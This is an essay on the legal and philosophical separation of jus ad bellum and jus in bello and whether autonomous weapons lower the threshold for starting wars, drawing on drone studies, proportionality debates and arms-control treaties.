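# The separation of jus ad bellum and jus in bello in debates over autonomous weapons

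## The two sets of rules on war and why they are kept apart

The law and ethics of war have two branches. Jus ad bellum covers when a state may resort to force, and jus in bello covers how the parties may fight. International lawyers keep the two apart. What soldiers may lawfully do does not depend on whether their state had a right to go to war, so the same rules bind an aggressor and its victim. This separation has come into dispute in the debate over autonomous weapons because some critics object that such weapons would make wars easier to start.

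### What the rules require

Philosophers usually state jus ad bellum as a list of conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives six. A war must have a just cause, meaning that it aims to avert the right kind of injury. A legitimate authority must wage it, really intend to achieve the just cause, and have a reasonable prospect of success. The war must be proportionate, meaning that the good it achieves as a whole outweighs the harm it causes. It must also be a last resort, with no less harmful way to achieve the just cause.

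Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law protecting war victims, names two exceptions in *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*: self-defence, and action that follows a UN Security Council decision. A state defending itself may use only the force it needs to repel the attack. That can be more than the attacker used, as the lawyer Kubo Mačák notes of the Falklands conflict in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024).

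The legal form of jus in bello is international humanitarian law (IHL), which consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later Protocols and customary law. The rule of distinction allows the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality in attack forbids a commander to launch a strike that he expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Commanders must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. Proportionality in attack applies to each strike, whereas proportionality in jus ad bellum weighs the harm of the whole war against its aim. A state could therefore fight a campaign in which every strike was proportionate, even though its aim did not justify the total number of deaths.

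### Two pilots, two targets

Suppose one state illegally invades another, and a pilot from each side bombs the other's ammunition depot. Both states have ratified the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. Under the Protocol, members of the armed forces have the right to take a direct part in hostilities, a depot counts as a military objective, and the rules on attacks apply "whether in offence or in defence". If the planners took the required precautions and expected no excessive harm to civilians, neither pilot has broken IHL.

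The next day each pilot bombs a crowded market of no military use. Both have committed a war crime, and the defender's pilot cannot excuse his by arguing that his country is the victim. If either pilot is captured, he becomes a prisoner of war, and his captors may try him for bombing the market but not for bombing the depot.

None of this excuses the invasion. *Separation between jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, a study in *The Military Law and the Law of War Review*, argues that each act of force in an international conflict remains subject to both bodies of law, and that the separation only keeps the result under one from affecting the result under the other. On that reading, the invader's strike on the depot complies with IHL but is also part of an unlawful use of force, for which his state is responsible.

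The example combines two claims that are easily confused. The philosopher Gerald Lang (2011), in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, calls them the Independence Thesis and the Equality Doctrine. Under the Independence Thesis, a verdict on the war does not settle the verdict on conduct within it, or the reverse. The defender's pilot, for instance, commits a crime at the market even though his country is right to fight. Under the Equality Doctrine, which goes further, the invader's pilot has the same permission at the depot as his opponent. The law accepts both claims, but one can accept independence and reject equality. Lang explains that critics of equality treat the two sets of rules as successive tests, so a side without a just cause cannot earn approval for its methods.

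Robert Kolb, a Geneva international lawyer, observes in *Exceptions to the Separation Between the Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that each set of rules is independent of the other, so a state gains no right to use force by complying with jus in bello. Belligerents are equal only under the rules they share, because a treaty binds only those that have accepted it.

The vocabulary can also cause confusion. In the summer of 2023 Ukraine was fighting in self-defence against Russia, but when its forces retook occupied land, they were the attackers under IHL and the Russian troops were the defenders. Marco Sassòli gives this example in his contribution to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* series.

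### How the separation came about

For centuries, soldiers on the unjust side were not thought to have an equal right to fight. In *Laws of War*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes how the classical writers, many of them theologians, applied the same natural law to soldiers as to private persons. Under that law, a man who fought without a just cause had roughly the same standing as a robber. The Italian jurist Pierino Belli wrote in 1563 that "where attack is justified there can be no lawful defence", a line that the Mises Review reproduces from McMahan's book *Killing in War* (2009).

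The idea that opposing sides in a war have equal standing came largely from the idea of state sovereignty. On McMahan's account, the view that states have no superior, which owed much to Hobbes, encouraged the belief that each was free to go to war when its interests required. Lawyers turned their attention to how wars were fought. Grotius had already noticed that peace treaties tended not to name the loser as the wrongdoer. Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), treated the right to go to war, right during war and right after war as distinct subjects. In 1906 the American scholar Amos Hershey wrote that, from a purely legal standpoint, all wars were "neither just nor unjust".

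When every state could lawfully go to war, there was little need to justify applying the same rules of conduct to both sides, because neither was fighting unlawfully. That reasoning no longer held after two world wars and the UN Charter, because in most wars between states one side was now breaking the law by fighting at all.

The Latin terms date from this later period, though they look older. Kolb's earlier article, *Origin of the twin terms jus ad bellum/jus in bello* (1997), dates their coinage to the time of the League of Nations and finds that they were little used before the late 1940s. According to the ICRC, they became common later still, about a decade after the Second World War.

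### The legal basis

The plainest legal statement of equality is in the preamble to Additional Protocol I. The parties declare that nothing in the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions legitimises aggression, and reaffirm that these treaties must be applied fully, in all circumstances, to everyone they protect, "without any adverse distinction" based on the nature or origin of the conflict or on the causes espoused by or attributed to either side. Mačák counts 174 states that have ratified the Protocol. The United States has not, but he points out that the Pentagon reaches the same conclusion in its *Law of War Manual*, based on the words "in all circumstances" in the 1949 Conventions.

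The general law of state responsibility allows self-defence to excuse the breach of some obligations, but Mačák argues that a victim of aggression cannot use it to excuse breaches of IHL. On this view, a state owes its duties under IHL to the entire international community, so the enemy's wrongdoing does not release it from them.

Thomas Wheatley, a US Army captain who teaches law at West Point, thinks lawyers infer too much from these texts. In the Lieber Institute's *The Myth of Jus ad Bellum–Jus in Bello Purity* (2025), he accepts that a good cause does not exempt a state from IHL, but argues that the cause can sometimes affect how the rules apply. In his view, a state fighting for survival may cause more civilian harm before that harm counts as excessive.

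One of his textual examples is weaker than it looks. The Protocol permits "any Party to the conflict" to destroy food supplies on land under its control when defending its own territory against invasion. An aggressor whose victim counter-invades could therefore use this permission too. His point about excessive harm is stronger. Mačák himself allows that a strike which brings a defending state much closer to repelling the invader yields an important military advantage. But the invader's commanders can count progress towards defeating the enemy's forces in the same way, so this concession does not by itself give the defender a looser rule.

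### Why the law treats both sides alike

Most people who fight believe their cause is just, and all of them claim it is. Sassòli argues that if the law relaxed its rules for the side in the right, the parties could never agree during the war on who had to obey which rules. Courts usually rule only after the fighting has ended, if they rule at all. In practice, both armies would apply the looser rules to themselves.

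Separating the two sets of rules also gives a soldier on the wrong side a reason to fight lawfully, because he has immunity for lawful attacks. If bombing the depot already made the invader's pilot a murderer, the threat of punishment would give him little further reason to spare the market.

The case for protecting civilians is simpler. People who live under the aggressor's government need protection from the defender's bombs as much as anyone, and, as Sassòli puts it, it is not their fault that "their" state broke the law.

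Belligerents and their supporters find this separation hard to accept. In 2024, Sassòli reported that Ukraine still violated the Third Geneva Convention by not giving the ICRC access to all its Russian prisoners of war, and that Western governments showed little concern. He considered Ukraine's violations less systematic than Russia's, but the episode suggests that sympathy for a cause readily turns into indifference to the treatment of the other side's soldiers.

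### Walzer, McMahan and the moral equality of soldiers

Michael Walzer, the American political theorist whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) did most to revive the subject, made a stronger claim than these arguments about which rules work. He held that soldiers on both sides are moral equals with an "equal right to kill". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, everyone starts with a right to life, and a person may be killed in war only if he has lost that right through his own actions. A soldier loses it by posing a threat, or by letting the army make him into a dangerous man. Since this is true of soldiers in either army, they do not wrong each other by fighting. Civilians do neither, so they keep their rights. Walzer added that rulers are responsible for the war itself, while soldiers, who are often young, ill-informed and under duress, are responsible only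 for how they fight.

McMahan's objection in *Killing in War* begins from ordinary self-defence. A bank robber who shoots a guard to stop the guard from killing him has no justification, because the robber had no right to be there with a gun. McMahan concludes that people do not forfeit their right to life merely by posing a threat. It also matters whether they have good reason to pose it. Soldiers who resist an invasion have such a reason, so they remain innocent in the relevant sense, and the invaders have no moral right to kill them. Walzer accepts the verdict on the robber but rejects the comparison with soldiers.

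McMahan also uses proportionality to argue against the moral equality of combatants. Civilian deaths at the depot are acceptable only if the strike does enough good to outweigh them, and the military gain from the invading pilot's strike only advances a wrong. According to the Stanford entry, no innocent deaths would have been proportionate to Iraq's seizure of Kuwaiti land and oil.

This objection seems to succeed against Walzer's argument as he stated it. Lang, who is sympathetic to ordinary soldiers, concedes that Walzer has not shown that they are justified in fighting an unjust war, and argues instead that their participation may be excusable. In *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Barry and Christie defend only a limited equality, which holds in some cases.

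But McMahan's view also has an awkward consequence. If responsibility for a wrongful threat makes a person liable to attack, then munitions workers, taxpayers and voters may be liable, while many ineffective or reluctant conscripts may not be. A threshold of responsibility high enough to protect these civilians would also protect many of the conscripts, which makes fighting even a just war very hard to justify.

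The two camps disagree less about the law than about the philosophy. McMahan holds that the legal rules of conduct should stay neutral between the sides, at least for now, although in *Laws of War* he hopes that new international institutions will eventually bring law and morality together. Seth Lazar notes in *The Morality and Law of War* that most of Walzer's critics reach quite conservative practical conclusions. Henry Shue and others defend equal rules directly by their results. They argue that soldiers told that their cause was unjust would ignore an order to lay down their arms, and that both sides would abuse any extra permission to do harm.

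So the invader's pilot may do wrong at the depot and still deserve no punishment for it. But McMahan sees a danger in people coming to believe that the legal rule is also a moral one. Soldiers who think they do no wrong by fighting in an unjust war fight with fewer qualms, which makes such wars easier for rulers to start.

### The 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion

The best-known strain on the separation comes from an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. As summarised in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), most of the opinion follows the orthodox view that force that is proportionate as self-defence must also comply with international humanitarian law (IHL).

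In one paragraph of its conclusions, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to IHL. But it said it could not decide whether this would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with the survival of a state at stake. This is a problem for the separation because self-defence is a reason for resorting to force. If it can make lawful an attack that IHL would otherwise forbid, the rules of fighting depend on why a state is fighting, and an aggressor cannot use the same exception.

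The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph, and it passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. The count is a poor measure of support for an exception because the opponents disagreed with one another. Judge Guillaume voted against the paragraph and wrote that the law cannot deny a state nuclear weapons as the ultimate means of its survival. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma also voted against it, but they had rejected the Court's finding that there is no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons.

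The judges in the majority also disagreed with one another. Bedjaoui held that the "intransgressible" norms of IHL bind a state even when its survival is threatened, and Judge Ranjeva stressed that the law of armed conflict applies to victim and aggressor alike. Judge Fleischhauer gave self-defence and humanitarian law equal rank and would have allowed nuclear use as a last resort in very narrow circumstances. Vice-President Schwebel, dissenting, complained that after months of study the Court had concluded that there was no law on the most important question put to it.

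In this passage, the Court expressed uncertainty and did not rule that a state's survival overrides IHL. An advisory opinion also does not bind states. Still, the Court left room for an argument that Wheatley now uses against strict separation. *Can jus ad bellum override jus in bello?* (2009) treats that argument as a threat to the protection that IHL gives whatever the cause of a conflict.

### Autonomous weapons

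An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have held their main talks on these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Writing in the *Midlands State University Law Review*, Chengeta and Manyatera (2026) describe the CCW as a framework centred on jus in bello.

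## How autonomous weapons might make war easier to start

The threshold argument is the objection that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start. If machines replaced soldiers, a government would expect fewer deaths on its own side, voters and parliaments would resist war less, and leaders would resort to force sooner. This causal prediction could fail at any step, and most of the evidence on these steps comes from remotely piloted drones.

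### Body bags and parliaments

In 2008 the US military had more than 4,000 ground robots in Iraq, most of them for bomb disposal. In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2008) thought the armed forces might soon let unmanned systems make their own decisions to kill. He regarded the number of body bags coming home as one of the main restraints on military action, and he expected it to weaken as machines took over the fighting. That number leaves out enemy soldiers and foreign civilians, so a weapon could make a war politically easier to start without lowering its death toll.

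Saving soldiers' lives is also the best reason to buy autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, interviewed in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), distrusted much of the enthusiasm for robot weapons but thought it admirable that weapons planners want to protect the people governments send into combat.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, wrote in *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008) that a government seeking an unpopular war must persuade its citizens, and that an estimate of how many of them will die is central to its case. Governments have therefore kept to relatively safe forms of fighting and paid for technology that promises fewer losses. Asaro feared that robotic soldiers would make it even easier to lead a reluctant public into war, whether or not the leaders' motives were just.

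In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) give the fullest account of the parliamentary step. They assume only that public opinion and legislatures help to deter democratic governments from aggressive campaigns, and that the return of coffins gives members of parliament a strong motive to supervise the executive. They do not rely on the disputed theory that democracies are inherently peaceful. If robots do the fighting, they argue, the public loses interest and then legislators do too. The executive then uses force more freely, and some of those uses will breach the UN Charter's ban on force.

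Amoroso and Tamburrini's main example is Syria in 2013, when the American and British governments dropped plans to attack the Assad regime, apparently because the public and legislators disapproved. The case shows that such opposition can stop an attack, but it is weak evidence that the opposition came from fear of casualties, because President Obama had proposed limited strikes without ground troops, which put few American lives at risk. The 2011 intervention in Libya, which they mention only in passing, fits their theory better. The Obama administration argued that it could continue the intervention without authorisation from Congress, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties.

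Some opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons agree that the weapons would make war easier to start, and welcome part of the result. The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof expects them to concentrate war powers further in the hands of the president, which would make presidents more willing to undertake humanitarian interventions. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that such interventions are unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation, so she has in effect predicted more violations of the UN Charter. Both sides expect more wars, but they disagree about which ones are worth fighting.

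In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) disputes the political theorist Heather Roff's 2015 claim that autonomous war becomes more likely as it becomes easier to carry out. He argues that cheap weapons do not by themselves lead a state to go to war, because a government that accepts the requirement of last resort will still try diplomacy first. He adds that the states able to build autonomous weapons are large, stable democracies whose institutions would supervise their use closely.

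Phillips's point about last resort describes how a conscientious government would behave, so it does little to predict what governments will do. On supervision, Phillips assumes what is in dispute, since Amoroso and Tamburrini predict that legislatures will supervise less once no soldiers are at risk. Phillips also leaves out authoritarian states with advanced arms industries. But those states are a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument too, because a ruler who already ignores public opinion has less political resistance to avoid.

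### A numerical example

Suppose a government values victory over its neighbour at 100 and gives itself a 0.5 chance of winning, so its expected gain from attacking is 50. It puts the harm it expects from the war, counting its soldiers' deaths and voters' anger, at 60. Attacking would leave it 10 worse off, so it holds back. If autonomous weapons then reduce the expected harm to 40, attacking would leave it 10 better off, and it goes to war.

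If the neighbour also acquires autonomous weapons, and they reduce the attacker's chance of victory to 0.35, the expected gain falls to 35 against costs of 40. An attack would leave the government 5 worse off, so it holds back again.

Whether autonomous weapons make war easier or harder to start therefore depends on who has them. Acquiring them lowers the chance of victory the attacker needs to make war worthwhile from 0.6 to 0.4, so the neighbour can deter it only by pushing the attacker's real chance below 0.4. Similarly, Amoroso and Tamburrini see no destabilising effect in Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts incoming rockets, or in the sentry guns on the border between the two Koreas.

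The example leaves out negotiation. When an attack is worth 10 to the aggressor, the neighbour could prevent it by offering a concession worth slightly more, and might well lose less this way than by fighting. Reducing the burden of war could then increase the number of successful threats without increasing the number of wars.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, explains why states might fail to settle a dispute without fighting. Most wars end in a settlement, so both sides would gain by agreeing to the same terms beforehand. They often cannot, because each has reason to exaggerate its strength and determination, and neither knows how a war would turn out. Fighting helps them reach a settlement partly by showing how much each side will suffer for what it wants. A state that risks only machines gives little proof of its determination, so its opponent has reason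 to hold out. Gartzke concludes that conflicts will become more frequent but less decisive.

Gartzke also doubts that the costs of such a war would stay low. If only one side has the machines, the weaker side avoids open battle and drags out the conflict. Soldiers who operate weapons from a distance are hard to reach, so civilians become more tempting targets. A government that foresaw this would expect to save less than the full 20 in the example, and it would stay at peace if it thought attacks on its cities would add more than 10 to its costs. These are deductions from a theory of bargaining, and he notes that there has never been a war without human combatants to check them against.

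### Wars that nobody chose

The calculation above assumes that a leader decides to attack, but automated systems could also start an exchange of fire that no leader has ordered. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this concern from a 2015 memorandum by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. The committee warned that opposing autonomous weapons would interact unpredictably and speed up battle, and that hackers might exploit their software and set off a conflict that neither government intended.

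Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with autonomous boats. One boat's software misclassifies a sharp turn as the start of an attack and the boat fires, the other returns fire as programmed, and nearby boats join in. Each navy may have tested its own software thoroughly, but neither could test it against the other's, which is secret. By the time the commanders find out, several boats have sunk. A human supervisor might not have had time to intervene. Iron Dome's operators can in principle stop it from firing, but Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the operators have only a fraction of a second to do so.

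This danger does not depend on voters or casualties, and it calls for a different remedy. If a person had to approve every shot, the exchange in the strait would slow down and might stop. The same rule would do little about the threshold effect, because a remotely controlled boat spares sailors' lives as well as an autonomous one does.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also warn that large swarms of very fast autonomous weapons might destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, and that autonomous underwater vehicles might track the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike. A state that feared for its arsenal would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if the underwater vehicles had killed no one. In the example, peace would then be worth less than zero to that state's government, because waiting would risk the loss of its arsenal.

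### Evidence from drones

Experiments can test whether lower risk to soldiers makes the public more willing to go to war. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a fictional news story about a planned American operation in Yemen, with roughly 300 readers per version. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, stop mass killing, punish a state that threatened oil shipments or protect a government from its internal opponents. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk, and their readers expected the fewest casualties.

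Participants supported drone strikes more than the use of ground troops for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except for humanitarian purposes, where they preferred piloted aircraft. But the differences were small. Average support stayed between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and using drones instead of troops affected support about as much as the participant's sex did. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could create a majority for war when the country is almost evenly divided, but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

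Walsh later found reason to doubt even this modest effect. People who read that commanders have chosen drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for troops, so they may be imagining a different conflict from people who read about ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three survey experiments in which they led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack then did not differ between the two. If the safety of American soldiers explained the earlier result, it should have affected support here too.

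This is a serious problem for the public-opinion step, but the surveys record only a first reaction to a proposal, whereas Sharkey and Asaro were also thinking of a public that watches coffins arrive for months. The surveys don't measure what leaders do, either. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies that found American presidents and national security officials more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. Leaders may fear casualties more than the public does, in which case removing soldiers would lower the threshold for war even if voters hardly noticed.

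Lin-Greenberg's own research examines what happens after a clash. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it and said this made a big difference.

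To test whether the absence of a crew explains such restraint, Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with national security practitioners. In each game a rival shot down an American military aircraft, and the players had to plan a response. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had people on board and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He expected the loss of a drone to cause less anger and less desire among players to weaken the rival's forces. The games supported this account, as did survey experiments with military officers.

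These results complicate the threshold argument but do not refute it. Lin-Greenberg accepts that states may send drones where they would not risk a crew, so there may be more incidents. However, he finds that each incident is less likely to escalate. Drones could therefore lead to more clashes but fewer wars, and a critic who counted every use of force as a war would miss the possible reduction in wars.

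### What autonomy adds to remote control

One objection to singling out autonomous weapons is that drones and cruise missiles already spare the soldiers of the side that uses them. Walsh and Schulzke argue that autonomy cannot make a drone pilot any safer, because the pilot already sits far from the battlefield, so it should not change public support for war by reducing casualties further.

Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, replies that remote control has kept unmanned weapons from large-scale use in aggressive operations. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a great deal of satellite bandwidth and a constant link to its operator, which an enemy can jam. An autonomous weapon needs no such link and can react faster. On this view, autonomy lets a state fight more wars without risking many soldiers. A government that could send only a few dozen drones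 against a poorly armed militia might be able to send thousands of autonomous weapons against another state's army.

Amoroso overstates his case when he writes that autonomous weapons cannot be jammed, because an enemy can still interfere with satellite navigation or deceive a weapon's sensors. But the need for a link to an operator does limit drones, and a weapon that works without one removes an obstacle to fighting on a larger scale. His reply answers the objection as far as capability goes, but it does not show that governments would use that capability to start wars.

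The stories about Yemen in the drone studies described air strikes on weak opponents believed to have no means of hitting aircraft, so the studies reveal little about support for a war against a well-armed state. People may also object to autonomy itself. Amoroso cites a 2017 Ipsos poll in which about three in ten Americans supported the use of autonomous weapons, so a government might lose as much support from voters who object to the weapons as it gained by sparing soldiers.

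The wargame results apply only partly to autonomous weapons. A state that loses an autonomous aircraft has lost no crew, so its leaders might show the same restraint as after the loss of a drone. But in every one of Lin-Greenberg's games, people decided how to respond. If software returns fire within seconds, leaders have no time to choose restraint. The games also examined attacks on drones, whereas an autonomous weapon could itself sink a crewed ship by mistake. The other side's leaders would then have deaths to answer for, as Russia's leaders did after Turkey shot down the Russian jet.

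The larger wars Amoroso has in mind are also those in which the enemy can do the most damage in return. A state that sends autonomous weapons against a militia may expect almost no deaths on its own side. If it sends them against a country with long-range missiles, it can keep its soldiers at home, but the missiles may still reach them and their families.

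## Whether a weapon can be judged by its effect on the resort to war

Even if autonomous weapons make governments quicker to go to war, a state does not necessarily break any rule by building or using them. The international lawyer Markus Wagner, whom Amoroso quotes, objects that whether a state has breached jus ad bellum "is independent from the type of weapon that has been used". An invasion is unlawful whether the invader uses soldiers or autonomous weapons, and a state that uses autonomous weapons to repel it is still defending itself.

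Amoroso finds this reasonable but incomplete, because the law of peace and security does more than sort uses of force into lawful and unlawful. He cites the UN General Assembly's 1984 Declaration on the Right of Peoples to Peace, which calls on states to direct their policies towards eliminating the threat of war. He therefore thinks one can ask whether a policy of allowing autonomous weapons makes the world more or less peaceful.

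The declaration provides weak support because it does not bind states. The UN Charter provides stronger support. Article 11 lets the General Assembly consider principles for regulating armaments as part of its work on peace, and Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans for such regulation. Neither article outlaws a weapon, but under both, arms policy is a means of preventing war. So the threshold effect can be a reason to make a new rule, even though it cannot show that a state has broken an existing one.

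### Proportionality and last resort

Many critics go beyond policy arguments and hold that autonomous weapons conflict with the ad bellum principles themselves, chiefly proportionality and last resort. Some philosophers answer that these principles are unsuitable for judging a weapon.

One objection to judging a weapon by its effect on the resort to war is that this effect is hard to calculate. Weighing the harm of a single war against its good already involves a great deal of guesswork. To show that a weapon leads to disproportionate war in general, a critic would have to add up the harms and goods of wars that nobody can yet foresee, each of which would affect the length and severity of the next. Walzer made a related point against General von Moltke, who thought the kindest war was a quick one. Walzer replied that if both sides abandon restraint, the war may turn out shorter or longer,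 and there is no general rule.

No one has a list of future wars, so no one can calculate that autonomous weapons fail the test. But governments decide about alliances and arms sales without such a list, by estimating what makes war more likely. Anyone who thinks these estimates are worthless also has no grounds for saying that the weapons don't make war more likely.

The same philosophers accuse both camps of confusing proportionality with precision. Precision is a property of a missile, whereas proportionality is a relation between the harm and the good of a particular war, so a very accurate missile can be used in a disproportionate war. They are right, and this is a fair criticism of enthusiasts who promise "more proportionate" wars. But it barely weakens Sharkey and Asaro's argument, which depends only on leaders expecting fewer of their own soldiers to die.

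The philosophers also argue that the requirement of last resort binds leaders however strongly they are tempted to go to war. If a president attacks before trying diplomacy, the fault is his and not his weapons'. This seems right as an account of blame. But states that expect some leaders to break the rule can reasonably restrict weapons that tempt them to, just as a bank forbids its clerks to steal and still locks the vault.

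Proportionality and last resort both compare harms, so a weapon that reduces harm changes what they permit. Suppose a war would kill 1,000 people and sanctions would achieve the same just cause but kill 800. Last resort then requires sanctions. If autonomous weapons reduce the war's deaths to 700, war becomes the less harmful option, and a government that chooses it does not violate the principle. Critics can therefore count against the weapons only the additional wars that the principles still forbid. There may be many of these if the weapons mainly protect the attacker's soldiers and leaders give little weight to anyone else's death.

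The last objection is that new weapons change what war is, as nuclear weapons did, so the numbers of wars before and after autonomous weapons are not comparable. One tally might count a clash between two crewless fleets as a war, while another counts it as an incident. Counting deaths and destruction instead avoids this problem, because they remain comparable whatever people call the fighting.

### A defender who sends only machines

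Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, avoids the problem of unforeseeable wars by starting with a single war, in which an aggressor threatens a state's territory or independence without justification and the victim plans to respond with only autonomous weapons. Roff argues that the victim is not permitted to fight this way, even though this looks like the easiest case in which to justify the weapons.

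She first observes that an invader who meets only robots threatens no soldier's life. He destroys property, and the law does not usually allow people to kill to defend property. Phillips answers that the victim's territorial integrity is still at stake, and so are the people behind the robots, who will live under occupation if the robots lose.

Roff anticipates this reply, and her main argument is about what happens later. A state must add up the benefits (b) and harms (h) of every stage of the war, T₀ to T_N, and fighting is proportionate only if

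P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, she counts harms of every kind but only those benefits connected to the just cause. Suppose the machines stop the first attack, for a net benefit of 30, but enrage the enemy population so much that the war drags on, for a net harm of 40. The total is −10, so the victim should not have fought that way.

Roff expects the later stages to go badly because the enemy would conclude that the other side did not think them worth the risk of a single soldier. She points to evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia helped armed groups to recruit, and argues that the hatred such attacks provoke makes a settlement less likely. She also expects other states to acquire autonomous weapons, and counts that arms race as a harm of the war.

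She calls these arguments conjectural. She reports that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, while about two thirds of civil wars end in surrender or destruction. Her argument about hatred makes the large assumption that autonomous weapons would bring the hatreds of a civil war to a war between states. Phillips replies that every imbalance causes resentment, including superior numbers or better ground, and that justice does not require a victim to appease the party in the wrong.

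The arms race argument against autonomous weapons is weaker than it was in 2015, because a state that now defends itself with such weapons adds little to a race already under way. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) reports that armies have already used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, though it is unclear whether those in Ukraine operated without supervision.

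Roff's formula also compares fighting with machines to giving in, although the victim could instead fight with soldiers, whose deaths are harms too. If fighting with machines scores −10, fighting with soldiers scores higher only if having a less embittered enemy prevents more harm than the soldiers' deaths add. Roff admits that her conclusion is counterintuitive, since it requires a threatened state to be willing to sacrifice its own people first.

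Her argument does expose a gap in Wagner's objection. A state may defend a small island with ships but not with nuclear weapons, because the harm of a nuclear war would be grossly disproportionate. The choice of weapon can therefore affect whether a particular war is justified, although no weapon makes every war unjustified.

### Three ways the law could respond

Suppose the invader and defender in the earlier example, who bomb each other's ammunition depots, each now send an autonomous weapon instead of a pilot. A critic might want courts to judge the invader's strike more harshly because such weapons helped the invader's government start the war. The invader's strike would then be a crime, while the defender's identical strike would be lawful. A treaty might instead ban only aggressors from using autonomous weapons.

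Both proposals breach the equality of belligerents, which Lazar (2017) traces to the preamble and Article 43 of Additional Protocol I. A ban that applied only to aggressors would achieve very little, since every government would claim to be the defender and keep its weapons.

A treaty that banned autonomous weapons for everyone would take its purpose from jus ad bellum, but it would forbid both sides to use them, whichever had started the war. This is consistent with the equality of belligerents, which requires the rules of conduct to be the same for both sides but lets states adopt such rules for any reason.

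States have limited weapons for such reasons before, under equal rules that gave no extra weapons to the side with the better cause. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one. The interceptors might have saved many lives in a war, but a state that felt protected might dare to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The preamble lists reducing the risk of nuclear war as one reason for the limits. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, partly to remove the capacity for surprise attack.

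These treaties limited what states could own or deploy in peacetime, whereas a ban on use would bind armies in battle, where the same rule can disadvantage one side more than the other. A small country that uses machines to make up for a shortage of soldiers would lose more from a ban than a populous invader would. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. IHL applies the same rules to both sides but does not guarantee the same effects, so a ban's unequal effects would not breach equality, though they are a reason to doubt that it would be wise.

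The precedents are also better evidence that such treaties are legitimate than that states will agree to them or keep them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo, in *Striking Power*, expect states to refuse limits on robotic weapons until they know more about how the weapons affect war and the balance of power. Compliance with limits on autonomy would also be harder to check. Satellites could observe radars and launch sites, but autonomy may be a software setting that doesn't change how a weapon looks from outside.

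### What a general ban would cost

Heller considers the threshold argument the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. He thinks the effect is almost certainly real, a stronger claim than the drone surveys support, but he finds the proposed ban ethically questionable because, if it fails to prevent a war, the leaders who started the war will not be the ones who suffer. The harm will fall on their soldiers and on those of a state such as Ukraine that is fighting for survival. Heller cites Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who liken withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to hostage-taking when the aim is to restrain politicians.

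Heller's example omits that a ban both sides obeyed would also take autonomous weapons away from the invader, so Ukraine's soldiers would face fewer of them. Anyone who rejects a ban because of the comparison with hostages should also reject the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which deliberately left whole populations exposed to nuclear attack so that neither government would be tempted to start a war. The supposed hostages may also benefit from a ban, because soldiers whose country stays at peace are safer than soldiers who go to war with autonomous weapons.

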